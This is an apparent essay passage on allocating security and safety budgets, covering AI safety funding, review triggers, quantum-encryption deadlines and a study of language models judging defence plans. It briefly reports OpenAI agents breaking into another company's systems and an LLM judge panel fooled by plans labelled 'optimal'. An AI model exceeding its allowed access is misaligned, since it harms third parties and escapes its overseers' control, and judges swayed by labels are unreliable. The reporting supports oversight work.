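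Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that the field was still underfunded. Philanthropists gave $9bn to $15bn to limit climate change in 2023, which the organisation estimated was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450m to $750m for AI safety. The comparison doesn't show that the next dollar would do more good there. The organisation also said it could usually find outside donors AI grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of its main funder, Good Ventures. This is partly because some groups need money from donors with different politics, and many don't want one donor to supply most of their budget. These are good reasons to want more funders, though the cost-effectiveness estimate comes from an organisation that was seeking them.

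Coefficient Giving still gets most of its money from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In its letter on 2025, Coefficient Giving reported directing over $200m from other donors, about a fifth of the total. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking, so grantmakers across the field are likely to make the same mistakes.

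#### Why the totals differ

Critics of the field report much larger sums. According to Fortune (2025), the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1bn to a small group of donors concerned with existential risk from AI, though Open Philanthropy disputed her account. Loi and colleagues had put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336m. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Weiss-Blatt's covers several donors, including Skype's Jaan Tallinn and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

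A report from the Bull Moose Project is harder to reconcile with the others. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about the report. The article claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9bn and had another $37.8bn in public pledges. The report itself put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at just over $611m. Most of the $5.9bn probably went to causes such as global health, because Coefficient Giving had directed more than $8bn to all its causes since 2014.

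The $37.8bn exactly matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) of what the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders would be worth if the company went public at its valuation at the time. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they haven't committed that money to AI policy. Anyone comparing totals should check which causes they include and whether the money has been paid.

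#### Money that depends on AI shares

Donations following Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could be far larger than all these sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains the terms. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. TechCrunch estimated these commitments at $156bn when the share price was about $95. Four days later, at $87.64 a share, they were worth about $144bn. The founders have made additional pledges, worth $112bn at the listing price, but these are not legally binding. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and founders may have to wait until November 2027.

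In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports a projection that the wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37bn a year to philanthropy, and calls the arithmetic behind it "napkin math". In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or how quickly. The new organisations may prefer to fund medicine, schools or poverty relief rather than work on either current AI threats or future risks.

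A funder with 60% of its capital in AI companies would lose almost half its total capital if their shares fell by 80%, and would have less to give. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely such a fall is within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the fall might not matter much, because money for AI safety would do less good if AI had stalled. That is a fair point about future AI, but someone would still need to examine the systems already in use. A malaria charity that depended on the same donors would be in a worse position, because malaria would be just as deadly after a crash.

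Dependence on AI wealth can also compromise the people who check AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) notes that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into another company's systems. If AI shares fund much of the independent scrutiny of AI companies, that scrutiny will be best funded when those companies are doing well. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI laboratories.

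To reduce the conflict, Coefficient Giving will normally give a malaria charity any shares it receives when it invests in a commercial AI or biosecurity company, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The funder then gains nothing if the company's value rises. But the arrangement doesn't cover wealth that its donors already hold in AI companies. Pollard reports that Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

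### Does concern about extinction take resources from present harms?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote their criticism for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. They want attention on who is accountable for the systems people use now. If legislators spend a session discussing superintelligence, they may have no time left for a welfare office whose software wrongly refuses claims. A company can also look responsible by warning about a distant danger while resisting rules on its current products.

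At least two studies have tested parts of the claim that concern about existential risk from AI diverts attention and resources from its current harms. Erich Grunewald's review, *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), looked at what happened after extinction risk became a major news story in the spring of that year. It considered new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, the funding of their organisations, and the history of environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have displaced concern about other problems. Grunewald found little sign of displacement in any of the five.

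The review can't rule out that the debate about extinction drew attention away from present harms. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after the release of ChatGPT, so attention to present harms may have risen less than it would have without that debate. Grunewald regarded none of the five kinds of evidence as conclusive alone.

An experiment can deal with that problem by giving similar people different things to read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three preregistered survey experiments and 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. In every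 condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person has a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because front-page space and parliamentary time really are limited, and a few headlines in a survey can't show how editors and legislators would divide them.

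A much larger surge of public interest came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute the surge partly to the heads of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people were discovering how often AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction.

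About five weeks later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). So the surge didn't stop officials from acting on a present harm, though they had probably begun preparing the case before the surge started. In the same week, a new federal task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. AlgorithmWatch could reasonably point out that this list omits discrimination.

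Unlike attention, a dollar can pay for only one thing, but total spending on both kinds of cause can rise if donors have more to give. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5bn to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, including $2bn to expand its work on malaria. They made this commitment while their spending on AI safety was nearly tripling. This is evidence that AI safety has not taken money from global health at this funder, although global health might have received even more if AI safety had received less.

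That evidence doesn't cover work on present AI harms, which competes more closely with AI safety for specialists, grantmakers and donors. To test whether funding for extinction risk crowds out this work, a researcher could measure how funders changed their grants to groups working on bias or online abuse after taking up extinction risk, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar funders that didn't take it up.

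## Reviewing the split and recognizing its failures

A split that was right in January can be wrong by June because the threats change and the people who chose it learn more about them. The bank's advisers began with a 10% chance that E is $64m, which puts about $1.5m of the $8m into defence against AI theft. Their low figure is based on two serious attempts a year and their high figure on eight, so the number of attempts staff log between January and March is evidence about which is right.

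### Deciding in advance what will move the money

The board can work out in December what each possible count would mean.

| Attempts logged, January to March | Chance that E is $64m | AI theft should get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | $0.7m |
| 1 | 9% | $1.4m |
| 2 | 28% | $2.5m |
| 3 | 61% | $3.4m |
| 4 | 86% | $3.8m |

If the board adopts this table before the year starts, nobody can argue in April that three attempts were a coincidence or that one was an emergency. The rule should also specify who moves the money and how soon. A count of zero could mean that the monitors missed real attempts, so the bank should cut spending after a quarter with no detections only if the monitors have also caught some staged attempts.

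To follow the table, the bank needs a reserve it can redirect in April. It would do better to spend the money in ways it can change, such as on quarterly contracts and on analysts who can work on either threat, than to leave it unspent. Leaving $1m unspent until April would raise the year's expected loss by nearly $0.1m, because three months without that protection would add more to the loss than the information from the count would save. (An idle reserve was worthwhile in the earlier case of a perfect test, which gives much better information.) If the bank could move its whole budget in April at no cost, the first review would lower the expected loss by about $0.4m.

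How often to review the split depends on how fast the threat grows. Suppose E is $4m in January and doubles every four months. The best split in January is $7m for fraud and $1m for AI theft. If the bank never changes it, the expected loss is $0.3m a year higher than necessary after one doubling, $1.6m after two and $5.3m after three. The bank should therefore review the split more often than the threat doubles, and an annual budget round may not be frequent enough. The bank can't observe E directly, so it has to estimate the doubling time from something it can count, such as attempts, or the number of steps an agent completes in a copy of the payment system.

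Each adviser should also write down a probability for an event whose outcome will be known by the end of the next quarter. Someone who believes the low figure should give a 9% chance to two or more attempts, and someone who believes the high figure should give 59%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If there are two or more attempts, the first adviser scores 0.83 and the second 0.17. If there are fewer, they score 0.01 and 0.35. One quarter's scores are weak evidence, but after three years the board should have a good idea whose numbers deserve more weight.

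Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* has a useful format for such records. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways round its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and a method for judging success, and it marked the goal complete in October. The page keeps the original wording, so readers can check whether the company later softened the goal. The forecast, "moderate confidence", is the weak part because nobody can score it as they could a probability such as 60%.

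### Triggers based on events and on expectations

The bank's table responds only to attempts that have already happened, while Anthropic's safety policy also lets the company act on what it expects. One of the policy's thresholds is met when the company can "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with automated research plausibly causing a substantial part of the doubling. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about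 a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

The months before the filing show how late a trigger can come when it depends on observed acceleration. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97, and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Some delay is unavoidable, because a benchmark can measure a model only after the research behind it is finished.

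Acting on expectations avoids the delay but makes the decision much harder to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but readers get the conclusion with little of the argument for it.

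It is also unclear what the trigger changed. The policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, but the filing described the company as still "evaluating the implications". The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outsiders can't tell whether the trigger had anything to do with the pause. Anthropic had also rewritten the trigger's definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the language could be clearer, which is a good reason to show a trigger to an outsider before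 adopting it.

The bank can get some of the benefit of a forecast by setting an observed trigger low. Suppose E doubles every four months, the figures are four months old when they reach the board, and a defence takes four months to install. If the board acts when the figures show $16m, E will be $64m by the time the defence works. To be ready at $16m, the board has to act when the figures show $4m. Anyone can check whether the figures have reached $4m, although choosing that threshold depends on a forecast of the doubling time. If there is no early signal to measure, the bank has only a forecast. It could then use the forecast to justify spending on cheap or reversible steps, such as design work and monthly rentals, and wait for observations before making large purchases.

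### Quantum code-breaking: spending before the first incident

Governments are already shifting money to defend against one security threat on expectation alone. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic and many bank payments. Nobody is known to have built one, so there are no recorded losses. But a spy can copy encrypted data today and read it once such a machine exists.

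The mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple test for whether an organisation is starting too late. It is too late if

x + y > z,

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how many years remain until a machine can break it. Suppose the bank must keep customer records secret for ten years, needs seven years to replace its encryption, and has 12 years before the machine arrives. Everything it sends between the second year and the seventh will then become readable while it is still sensitive. An instruction to make a payment needs to stay secret only briefly, so x is close to zero and the bank has more time.

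Nobody knows z, so the bank needs to estimate the probability that the machine will arrive within x + y years. If hurrying would cost an extra $1m and prevent a $20m exposure, the bank should hurry once that probability passes 5%.

Governments set these deadlines in plans they issued between 2022 and 2025.

| Who must move | Earlier deadlines | Final deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users of US federal encryption standards (draft plan) | Phase out common key lengths after 2030 | No vulnerable methods after 2035 |
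| US national security systems | New purchases must comply from January 2027 | 2035 |
| British organisations | Plan by 2028, most important systems by 2031 | 2035 |
| EU member states | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk systems by the end of 2030 | As many systems as feasible by 2035 |

This spending is easier to justify than most spending on AI threats. Researchers know which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve, and the US standards agency, NIST, published its first three replacement methods in August 2024, so organisations have something specific to buy. Progress towards an attack can also be measured before one happens. In 2019 the Google researcher Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit key would take 20 million quantum bits, and by 2025 Gidney had cut the estimate to under one million.

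Even so, the earliest buyers could have chosen badly. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the candidate replacements, in about an hour on a single processor core. The safest early purchase is a list of every place the organisation uses encryption, along with software that lets it switch methods. For AI theft the bank has no equivalent list, no standard defence and no single date to prepare for. It can still compare lead time with warning time, but it can't be as confident that the money will buy something that works.

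### Counts, headlines and stories

Budgets drift towards work that produces numbers. A fraud team can report that it blocked 4,000 payments last month, whereas the staff who removed AI agents' access to the payment system can report only that nothing happened. The loss records behind such numbers are also biased. The drift is visible when teams justify budget requests by counting activity, such as alerts or blocked payments, instead of losses prevented. The board should ask each team what its last million dollars saved and what the next would save. It can also measure the emerging threat by having staff stage thefts and count how many succeed.

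News of an attack can move a budget much further than it should. Suppose criminals use AI agents to rob another bank, and the board wants to triple spending on AI theft the same week. The advisers' low figure implies one theft per bank every 50 years, or about two a year in a country with 100 similar banks. The high figure implies 64 a year. One or two reported thefts a year are therefore evidence for the *low* figure, if banks disclose most thefts. People overreact because they compare the incident with zero instead of the number they should have expected. A sign of this mistake is a budget that jumps after each headline and sinks back when coverage fades. The remedy is to write down the expected number of incidents beforehand, next to the triggers.

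A vivid story can have the same effect even when no incident has occurred. Suppose an adviser describes, hour by hour, a swarm of AI agents emptying the bank of $2bn over a holiday weekend. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If the theft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it adds $2m to the mean of E, which justifies about $0.2m more for defending against AI theft. A board can spot the problem by asking how much the adviser would request if the chance were ten times smaller. If the amount stays the same, the adviser ignored the probability. A loss that would ruin the bank deserves more weight than its expected value, but the board should add that weight openly, for example by capping the total that can leave the bank in one weekend.

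### Meeting a checklist and stopping

An organisation that can't measure its security may aim for a certificate instead. Kanai and Matsuura modelled how this could happen under Japan's star ratings. In their main simulation, three stars cost a firm 60,000 units of money and four cost 75,000. The firm gets three stars once about 11% of the market has adopted the ratings, because it would otherwise lose customers. It moves up to four at about 66%, because the higher rating attracts new customers.

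They then cut the cost of three stars to 50,000, and the firm never moved up to four, however widely the market used the ratings. By the model's formulas, the fourth star brings at most 20,000 in extra profit and prevents about 4,400 in losses, so its total benefit is just short of the 25,000 it now adds to the cost. In the model, making three stars cheaper also reduces the protection they give. A real subsidy would not, so the fourth star would prevent even smaller losses and the firm would have even less reason to pay for it.

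Kanai and Matsuura chose these numbers to illustrate the effect and did not observe any firms. The result also depends on the size of the cut, since a cut to 51,000 would probably not have trapped the firm. They recommend creating more business that only firms with four stars can win, which making the lowest rating cheaper can't do. They also argue that legal requirements, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, could have the same problem, since a fine for missing the minimum gives firms no reason to exceed it.

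In a bank, the sign of this failure is spending that peaks before each audit and stops once the checklist is complete. A supervisor can make it less likely by measuring results, such as how long the bank takes to notice a staged theft.

### Rewarding the rescue

Prevention has a political disadvantage because nobody sees the disasters it prevents. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured the effect of this disadvantage using disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in more than 3,000 US counties. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on disaster relief and $195m on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 when they included later years.

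Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1% rise in relief across the whole country would win one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. The reward for relief came entirely from payments to individuals, not from money for shared needs such as clearing debris.

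The margin of error in the underlying estimate gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 around the $7.37 figure, though even the bottom of that range is a good return. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably achieve less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

Others dispute the explanation that voters don't care about prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found in national surveys that large majorities wanted more of it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. They also found that ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, and they cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Voters can want prevention and still fail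 to reward it, because they can't reward spending they don't know about. If so, officials who pay for prevention should publicise it.

Company boards may well make the same mistake as voters. A security chief who stops an attack in front of the board gets thanks and a larger budget, while one who made the attack pointless by limiting transfers has nothing to show. A sign of this mistake is that the board approves emergency money within days but leaves maintenance requests waiting for months. The board can correct this by setting the prevention budget before any incident and asking for regular reports on near misses and failed staged attacks.

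### Handing the choice to a language model

A board might ask a language model to choose the best split from its options. Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works in *Structured but Fragile*. They gave four models maps of seven networks, showing the routes an attacker could take, along with a list of controls and a budget, and compared the models' choices with the mathematical optimum. The models came close on the simpler networks but fell clearly short on the more complex ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the models saw only ratings such as "high" or "medium", while the mathematical method used numbers.

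The models were less reliable as judges of other people's plans. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent), a panel of four models gave the optimal plans an average of 4.82 and deliberately poor plans 1.76. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the poor plans "optimal defender" and changed nothing else, the poor plans' average rose to 3.44. When a different prompt asked for numerical scores and didn't mention reducing risk, the mislabelled plans scored higher than the optimal plans 71% of the time. A vendor that calls its package "optimal" could get the same advantage.

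Without the network map or the names of the controls, the panel's favourite plan was to buy the most effective controls, wherever they were. A board that pastes in a list of products and prices can expect this kind of answer.

The judges included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may be harder to fool. A board can test a newer model by submitting the same plan twice under different names. If the score changes, the board should ignore both. It can also ask the model to write a program that finds the best plan, which is easier to check. When Malacaria and Zhang asked models to do this, the programs found the optimum whenever they finished in time, but two of the four ran out of time on some larger networks. The bank's staff could then spend their time on the program's inputs, which are the least certain part.

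### A checklist for judging someone else's split

| Ask | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Where does each loss figure come from, and what did anyone observe in one of the counted cases? | The trail ends at a vendor's summary or a news story |
| What is the range for the emerging threat, and which mean did the planner use? | A single figure, or no figure and no money |
| What did the last million spent on each threat save, and what would the next one save? | Totals of alerts, staff or tools |
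| Who has tested that each defence works? | Only the seller |
| What will attackers do once these defences are in place? | The plan uses last year's attack rates unchanged |
| In which future does the split do badly, and how plausible is that future? | "None", or a future that nobody has given a probability |
| Has the planner looked for measures that help against both threats? | Every purchase belongs to one threat |
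| How long will each defence take to work, and how large will the threat be by then? | The plan uses today's threat for a defence that arrives next year |
| Which observations will move money, how much will move, and who decides? | "We will monitor the situation" |
| When is the next review, and how fast is the threat growing? | The threat could double twice before anyone looks again |
| How did last year's forecasts score? | Nobody wrote any down |
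| Who gains if the reader believes the figures? | The same people who supplied them, with no outside check |
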